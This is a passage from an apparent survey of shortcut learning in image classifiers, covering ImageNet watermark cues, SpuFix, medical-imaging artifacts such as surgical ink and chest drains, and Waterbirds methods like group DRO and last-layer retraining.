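Since the features did not change, they must already have contained enough information to recover about 20 of the 25 lost points. The text can therefore have caused at most about 6 points of the loss by hiding information, which is close to the total drop from English or Arabic text. The other 20 came from how the original final layer used the features. The learned link to "carton" caused part of that loss, and links to other classes probably caused part too. Some of it may also have been a general reaction to unfamiliar marks, like the fall in accuracy that Nagarajan and colleagues caused by brightening a line unrelated to any class. The published numbers do not separate these effects.

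The remedy works only for a cue that somebody has identified. Altering the texture of the training images, which targets a different cue, made the network slightly more dependent on the watermark.

Bykov and colleagues propose leaving out the features most sensitive to watermarks when reusing an ImageNet network's features in a classifier for another task. They ranked the features of one such network, DenseNet-161, by their response to Chinese watermarks. On Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photographs, leaving out the most sensitive 0.5% of features greatly reduced the new classifier's response to watermarks, and leaving out as many as 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy.

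*SwordBench* (2026) deliberately creates a spurious cue by writing each class's name on the training photographs of ten ImageNet classes. It then tests ways of editing the internal representations of CLIP and two other image models when a photograph carries a misleading name. This test includes only pairs of class and text for which the watermark clearly lowers accuracy, so the results describe especially damaging watermarks rather than typical ones.

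### Finding cues in all 1,000 classes

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all of ImageNet for cues that can make a network predict a class even without the object. They started from a ResNet-50 trained so that small adversarial changes to the pixels don't change its prediction. Images optimized to activate such a network tend to show recognizable objects, whereas images optimized for an ordinary network look like noise.

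Their method, class-wise neural PCA, splits the network's score for a class into parts. Let $\phi(x)$ be the 2,048 features that the final layer receives and $w_k$ the weights it uses for class $k$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$, and the class score $f_k(x)$ is the sum of these entries plus a constant. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which $\psi_k$ varies most among the training photographs of class $k$. With $\bar\psi_k$ for the average over those photographs and $t_l$ for the sum of the entries of $v_l$, the contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

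$$\alpha_l(x) = t_l \, v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big), \qquad f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}.$$

A direction often corresponds to a subset of the photographs. For the class "hummingbird", the second direction responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs. Its contribution is between −1.0 and 2.2 for five random hummingbird photographs, and between 5.6 and 7.5 for the four hummingbird photographs with the strongest response. For ten photographs of feeders or red flowers without a hummingbird, the contribution is between 2.9 and 5.9, and the network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 78% to 94%. A contribution of 4 multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" against any other class by about 55.

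For each of the 128 strongest directions in a class, the researchers started from a grey image and changed it to increase $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. For each of these ten, a person looked at the generated image, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps of the relevant areas. A direction counted as a cue if all of these pointed mainly to something other than the class object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. The first labeller marked 337 directions, and a second confirmed 322 of them, in 233 classes.

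Neuhaus and colleagues compare this with an earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, which reported 630 cues in 357 classes but used looser criteria. It examined single features rather than directions, and several of these features often responded to the same photographs. It missed the feeder, the graffiti that goes with "freight car", and the eucalyptus leaves that go with "koala".

The cues also affected ordinary networks. The researchers sorted 9 million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by $\alpha_l$ and looked for pictures with the cue but without the object. For "hummingbird", they found 77 such pictures that the robust network and three ordinary ones all classified as hummingbirds. Most showed red flowers, because OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders. The researchers therefore added feeder photographs from Flickr. The networks classified even the feeders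 with bees on them as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

A cue can also appear with two classes. Jets of water occur with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training data, so the networks classify many fountains as fireboats. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this example, treating the water jet as a known cue for a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats.

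### How strongly ImageNet models rely on these cues

Spurious ImageNet contains 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the missing object. Because the second condition selects photographs that networks misclassify, the collection can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often they would mistake an ordinary picture of a feeder for a hummingbird.

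Accuracy has no meaning for such photographs, so Neuhaus and colleagues again use the AUC, here the chance that a model assigns the class a higher probability on a validation photograph of the real object than on a cue-only photograph. A model that ignored the cue should reach 1. The table gives the mean over the 100 classes, before and after the correction called SpuFix.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
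|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

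More accurate models generally did better. One exception was ConvNeXt-L, which scored below the ordinary ResNet-50 when both had trained only on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-L was probably at a disadvantage, though, because the photographs were selected partly by using ConvNeXt-B, a smaller version of the same model.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910. The larger version has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training penalizes a network for confusing a flag with a flagpole. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 standard classes then removes some of the benefit, and it lowered ViT-B's score from 0.931 to 0.917.

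A network can have a high AUC and still misclassify many images, because AUC compares probabilities and does not count predictions. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the pretrained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 but classified more than 70% of the cue-only photographs as quills. For "puck", it had an AUC of 0.69 and classified all 75 cue-only photographs as pucks. The puck in the training photographs is often tiny or invisible, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the object and instead recognizes ice hockey players and the edge of the rink.

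*SpurLens* (2025) tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, on the same 100 classes. A language model first suggests 32 possible cues for each class. For each cue, the researchers compare how well a model recognizes the object in the 50 photographs with the most of that cue and in the 50 with the least. For the American alligator, the cue with the largest difference was water for GPT-4o-mini (17.3 points) and LLaVA 1.6 (21.3 points), and lily pads for Llama 3.2 (24.7 points). These figures are somewhat too high because each is the largest of many differences. For the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the largest difference was under 7 points in every model, so these models do not need a typical background for every class.

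### Subtracting the cue from the score

Neural PCA also suggests a correction, because it expresses the cue's contribution as a separate number. SpuFix subtracts that number whenever it is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of directions that the labellers marked as cues for class $k$. A feeder then can no longer raise the "hummingbird" score through its marked direction. The method keeps negative contributions because they do not represent the cue.

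To correct a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in its weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training photographs of the class. They compute this direction in closed form, so the correction needs no new labels or retraining.

The robust ResNet-50 gained most, with its mean AUC rising from 0.630 to 0.763 and its AUC for "flagpole" from 0.279 to 0.819. An AUC of 0.279 means that the network usually gave a higher "flagpole" probability to pictures of flags alone than to pictures of real flagpoles. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points, partly because the correction removed correct answers that the network had based on spurious features. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the cropped validation photograph often does not show the object, so the network can only identify the class from other features.

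For most other networks, accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points, but mean AUC also rose only slightly, often by less than 0.01. The corrected directions come from the robust network, so they may only loosely match cues in other networks.

SpuFix and Spurious ImageNet both use $\alpha_l$, so Neuhaus and colleagues also tested SpuFix on photographs chosen without it. They collected ten cue-only pictures for each of three classes. SpuFix reduced the number of pictures that the robust network mislabelled as "hummingbird" from 6 to 3, as "gondola" from 8 to 4, and as "flagpole" from 7 to 0. Some of the new labels were no better, with several flags labelled "parachute", one feeder "lipstick" and another "vase".

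### Cue-only inputs and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

When none of the available labels fits an input, a system could decline to answer. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to make this possible. They score each input and reject those that score below a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measure the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

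In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested whether spurious cues make out-of-distribution detectors fail. They trained a network on Waterbirds, where the background is the cue for the type of bird, and then showed it landscapes without birds. For comparison, they used images of house numbers and other scenes that contain neither the birds nor the cue. They also varied how many of the training birds appeared against the matching background.

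| Training birds on the matching background | False positives, landscapes without birds | False positives, images without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The detector accepted 74% of the empty landscapes when the background predicted the bird and 60% when it did not. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from how closely an empty landscape resembles the training images. The rates varied by about 12 points between runs, so the increase from 60% to 74% is uncertain. The classifier's answers are more direct evidence that it relied on the background. It called 93.9% of the water scenes waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes landbirds.

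The same thing happened on CelebA portraits, where the task was to recognize grey hair and most grey-haired people in the training data were men. The network classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, and the detector classified 71.3% of them as in-distribution, compared with only 13.9% of images without faces.

Ming and colleagues compared five detection scores and found that the better ones helped mainly with the easier images. On Waterbirds, the two scores that use the network's internal features instead of its outputs cut the false positive rate to below 1% for images without the cue, but even the best of the five accepted 58% of empty landscapes. On CelebA, all five accepted at least 71% of the images of bald men.

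## Medical images: surgical ink, drains and hospital markers

Clinical work leaves marks on medical images. Doctors draw on skin before they operate, for example, and radiology technicians put metal letters in the corner of an X-ray. These marks can reliably accompany a diagnosis in the training data, but they differ between clinics and between patients.

### Ink around a mole

Neural networks can classify close-up photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) measured how this ink affected a network that was approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 photographs. Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They made a third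 set of images by cropping out the ink by hand.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network flags, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it does not flag. The AUC measures how well the network ranks melanomas above harmless moles. By these counts, the ink lowered overall accuracy from 86% to 55%.

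The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The ink raised the moles' melanoma scores, which pushed many of them over the threshold for being flagged as melanoma but left most ranked below the actual melanomas. In a clinic where only some lesions carry ink, inked moles would be ranked against unmarked melanomas, and the AUC would probably fall more.

Cropping gave better results than never applying ink, so it must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by also removing the surrounding skin. The drop in specificity from 84.1% to 45.8% is therefore the better estimate of the ink's effect.

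Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training data, but they did not test this. Heat maps linked the false alarms to the ink. The shift in scores toward melanoma is weaker evidence, because in a task with two answers any disturbance that changes the score must move it toward one of them.

Ink is still present in standard training data. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found ink on 621 of the 25,331 skin photographs in the ISIC 2019 collection, rulers on 3,445 and dark corners on 9,187. They published masks of these marks so that other researchers can remove them. Ink is on only 2.5% of the images, but in the worked example a stamp on 3% of one class was enough to halve accuracy when it appeared on every image. Whether a model trained on ISIC 2019 would learn such a link depends on which diagnoses the ink appears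 with, and the paper does not report that.

General-purpose models that accept both images and text are also vulnerable to deliberate additions. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026), a single misleading word on a skin image or in its metadata cut the accuracy of three such models to near zero.

### The hospital as a cue for pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest radiographs from two American institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University's hospital network.

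Much of the 0.931 AUC came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, because more than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and only about one in five of the images without pneumonia did. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from both. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but other parts of the picture also revealed the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so a network could still identify it if the tokens were covered.

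The pooled test score of 0.931 overstated how well the network performed within its own hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, since identifying the hospital does not help when every image comes from the same one. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than either of these.

A second experiment gives some evidence of actual harm. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied how many of the pneumonia cases came from each while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

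| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled test, but its scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection has only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Balancing the rates closed the gap between the two tests, mostly by lowering the inflated pooled score.

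The problem can also occur when all the training data come from one hospital. A network identified without error whether portable radiographs from Mount Sinai were taken in the emergency department or on the inpatient wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the inpatient wards.

### Text markers and COVID-19

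Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built training sets by taking infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so any visible difference between the sources separates the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a set in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positives were 408 radiographs from a repository that collected them from publications and websites, and the negatives were the NIH's collection of 112,120 radiographs.

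Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from hospitals in one region of Spain. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also appeared in a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so mismatched labels are unlikely to explain it.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one (dividing them by about 280). Few of the 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size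 had as large an effect. The published figures describe one pair of images, so they show that the markers can have a very large effect, but not how often they determine the prediction.

Patient position also affected the model's output. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

Networks trained on the Spanish radiographs also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other one, even though both classes had been collected in one region. Testing at a new hospital can also miss a cue that is present at both sites. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so either could have supported some of the remaining accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

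One correction is to erase the text before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) tests this on a different task, recognizing frontal views. A network trained on unedited radiographs became significantly less accurate when the text was missing, while networks trained without text did well regardless of the removal method. Erasing text does not remove the other traces of a hospital that Zech and colleagues found across the whole image.

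### Symbols planted on radiographs

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, planted the cue themselves, whereas the researchers in the hospital and COVID-19 studies had to infer what the network had learned. They gave each of five chest findings, such as an enlarged heart, its own symbol. Of the training radiographs, 81% carried the symbols for all the findings the patient had, 9% carried the symbols for all the findings the patient did not have, and 10% carried none.

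They compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 image network. The supervised version learned from the five labels. The other learned, like CLIP, to match each radiograph with its written report. They then trained both further on symbol-free images, a random 1% of another collection called CheXpert. They tested both on 234 radiographs under three conditions: without symbols, with each finding's symbol only on patients who had the finding ("right"), and with the symbol only on patients who did not ("wrong"). The table gives the mean AUC over the five findings.

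| Training | Further training on clean images | No symbols | Right symbols | Wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no symbols | no | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised, with symbols | no | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Supervised, with symbols | yes | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image and report, with symbols | no | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Image and report, with symbols | yes | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

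An AUC of 0.001 means that the supervised network gave nearly every healthy patient a higher disease score than nearly every sick one. On images without symbols, it did as well as a network trained only on such images, so testing it on them would not have revealed the problem.

Further training on clean images barely helped the supervised network, probably because clean images contain no symbols, so relying on symbols doesn't raise the training loss and isn't corrected. The network trained on reports recovered much more, from 0.165 to 0.648. Palepu and Beam attribute its advantage to the reports, which provide a richer training target than five yes-or-no labels.

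However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reports, because the supervised network kept its final layer for the further training while the other network got a new one. A new final layer trained only on clean images starts with no link between symbols and findings, and replacing the final layer of an ImageNet network had already removed most of its sensitivity to watermarks. Giving the supervised network a new final layer as well would have shown how much of the advantage came from the reports.

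### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is visible on later radiographs. A network that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung will find patients who are already being treated, and may miss untreated patients, whose lives can be in danger.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review a network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then annotated drains throughout the test set, and 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Part of this gap could come from how visible the collapse is, which may also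 differ between treated and untreated lungs.

Drains can also make a model appear biased between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a significant difference in performance between men and women on CheXpert, where drains are not equally common in both sexes. The difference was no longer significant in a test set where the same proportion of men and women had drains.

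The failure persists in newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on radiographs and reports. Five detected collapsed lungs better in patients with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall score adjusted for how rare the condition is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this is only weak evidence that it ignores drains, because its AUC for collapsed lungs on another dataset was only 0.45. Training on reports may not protect against this cue because radiologists write about drains, though they would have no reason to mention a planted symbol.

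In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller gap for one of these models. Simple classifiers trained on MedCLIP's internal features reached an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. But each group contains both healthy and collapsed lungs with the same drain status, so drains cannot change the ranking within a group much. A small gap is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software produced them for the images without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected had visible drains despite the label "no drain".

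### Correcting for the drain

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested what happens when the presence or absence of a drain suggests the wrong diagnosis. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others had none. One test set contained only patients who fit this pattern, and the other contained only patients who didn't. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, and fitted small classifiers on top of two large pretrained medical models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. The table shows the AUC before and after a correction called recalibration.

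| Model | Drain fits | Drain misleads | Drain fits, recalibrated | Drain misleads, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

DenseNet's drop from 0.995 to 0.226 could happen without any fault in its training. In the worked example, a drain adds $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ to the log-odds of a collapsed lung, and a missing drain subtracts the same amount. Suppose the rest of the image supports an AUC of 0.73 and contributes normally distributed log-odds. A classifier that gave the drain the correct weight would then have an AUC of about 0.99 when the drain agrees with the diagnosis and 0.12 when the two disagree.

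Recalibration undoes this weighting without retraining the network. It adjusts the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Kina and Petersen also tried last-layer retraining on DenseNet, which reached 0.806 when the drain matched the diagnosis and 0.452 when it did not. Recalibration overcorrected the two pretrained models, which then did better when the drain did not match the diagnosis than when it did. The results are averages over ten training runs, but the CheXpert test data contained only 100 images.

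Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, which a second classifier could detect. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a system that detects both collapsed lungs and chest tubes, and reports comparable performance on collapsed lungs with and without a tube. Only 39 of its 195 collapsed lungs had no tube, though, so there is much uncertainty about the system's performance on untreated patients.

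## Waterbirds: methods that are given the groups

Recalibration for chest drains works only if somebody knows which images show a drain. Other corrections need the same kind of annotation, and researchers often test them on Waterbirds, where it is already available because the dataset's makers chose the background for every picture.

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from CUB, a dataset covering 200 bird species, and pasted each one onto a photograph of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

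| Group | Training photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so the rare groups have enough photographs to measure accuracy. The average accuracy still weights each group by its share in the table.

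Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With ERM, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. A 40% error rate on images of waterbirds on land would lower the average by only half a percentage point.

### Group DRO

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss in group $g$, the objective is

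$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because no mixture of groups can have a higher loss than its worst group. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs changes the weights gradually:

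1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, and one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ a step size. Then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Update the network on this example, with the update scaled by the group's new weight.

This example uses invented losses and $\eta = 0.5$. In the first step, the sampled image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2, so its group's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1} = 2.72$ before the division. In the second step, the image is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, so its group's weight grows by a factor of only $e^{0.05} = 1.05$.

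| Weights | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After step 1 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| After step 2 | 0.182 | 0.173 | 0.471 | 0.173 |

The scale is 0.475 for the first update and 0.182 for the second. Because the factors multiply, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of $\eta$ times the sum of its sampled losses so far, so a group whose losses stay high keeps gaining weight.

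Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of this procedure shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps if the loss is convex. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so for networks the evidence is experimental. The extra computation takes less than 5% of the training time.

### Why group DRO fails on a network that fits everything

A ResNet-50 is overparameterized for this task, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example. After ordinary training, it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs in every group. When every training loss is close to zero, so are the average and the maximum, and ERM has already solved the group DRO problem. The factor $e^{\eta\ell}$ in the algorithm is then about 1, so the group weights stop changing. Group DRO therefore did no better than ERM.

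The errors appear only on new photographs. The network can fit the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land by memorizing them, as the linear classifiers of Puli and colleagues memorized their exceptions, but this does not help it classify new birds.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting every training example. They either raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its usual value or stopped training after one epoch (one pass through the data).

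| Training | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 300 epochs | 60.0% | about the same |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under the strong penalty, the network could not fit every training example, and ERM got most of a small group wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on the training data was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. But the restrictions also make ERM much worse than it needs to be, so the gaps of 63 and 79 points overstate the benefit of group DRO. Its gain over ERM under the usual settings is about 25 points.

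Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. For $C = 2$, the value that did best on the validation data, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training therefore gives the small group more weight even when the two groups' original losses are equal. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points, to 90.5%.

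The group labels do not have to be perfect. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the spurious cue, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. Wearing lipstick is closely correlated with gender, so a less correlated attribute would probably do worse.

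### Balancing the groups

A simpler approach is to make the groups equally common in training. Subsampling keeps 56 photographs from each group, 224 in total, and discards the other 95%. Reweighting keeps all the photographs but draws from each group equally often, so each photograph of a waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each photograph of a landbird on land.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared subsampling and reweighting with group DRO and ERM. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% for subsampling, 87.6% for reweighting, 87.1% for group DRO and 85.5% for ERM. The standard deviation between runs was 3.4 points for group DRO and between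 1.0 and 1.6 for the others, so the order of the three methods that use groups in training is uncertain.

ERM's 85.5% is more surprising, because Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% with the same type of network. Much of the difference probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues did not use group labels to train ERM, but they did use them to choose its settings and stopping point. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of these four methods, averaged over Waterbirds and three other datasets, fell by 10 to 17 points. Group labels helped less in training, where group DRO beat ERM by an average of 7 points.

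Group DRO clearly beat balancing on only one of the four datasets, MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and reweighting scored 69.6%. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences for natural language inference, and the cue is negation words. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for a cue that appears in only a small share of the examples.

Reweighting and subsampling produce the same mix of groups, but they behave differently in an overparameterized network. With a linear classifier and no regularization, gradient descent approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without reweighting. Subsampling can change that classifier by removing examples that determine the margin. Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only a weak penalty and ruled out early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points on average over the four datasets, group DRO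 lost 10.3, and subsampling lost 1.5.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger networks had higher worst-group error when trained with reweighting, but lower worst-group error when trained with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained with subsampling had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

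Surprisingly, 224 photographs are enough. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they did not have to learn what a bird looks like from the 224 photographs.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ERM on all the training data, ignoring the groups. Then they discard its final linear layer and fit a new one to a group-balanced part of the validation set, which for Waterbirds has 133 photographs per group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They fit it ten times on different balanced samples and average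 the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the model ignored a background that matches the bird 95% of the time.

The features must already have contained the information that the new layer used, as with the ImageNet watermarks. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on different versions of Waterbirds, then testing each network on birds with their usual backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey.

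| Training photographs | Worst-group accuracy, land and water | Worst-group accuracy, grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on the matching background | 38.4% | 94% |
| All on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On pictures with no background, the network trained without any waterbirds on land did about as well as the one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's score is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. The stamp example had the same structure, with one term for the core feature and one for the cue. Retraining the last layer shrinks the term for the cue.

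This account does not fully explain the last row. That network was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on land and water backgrounds was still only 75.2%. An unfamiliar background therefore lowers accuracy even when the network has not linked it to a label, much like the brightened line in the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues.

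The bird features may also come from ImageNet rather than from ERM on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit as the cue and a harder picture as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, a new last layer still worked if the core feature was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but it worked less well if the core feature was a vehicle photograph. ERM can therefore fail to learn a core feature properly when that feature is much harder than the cue and no training example separates the two.

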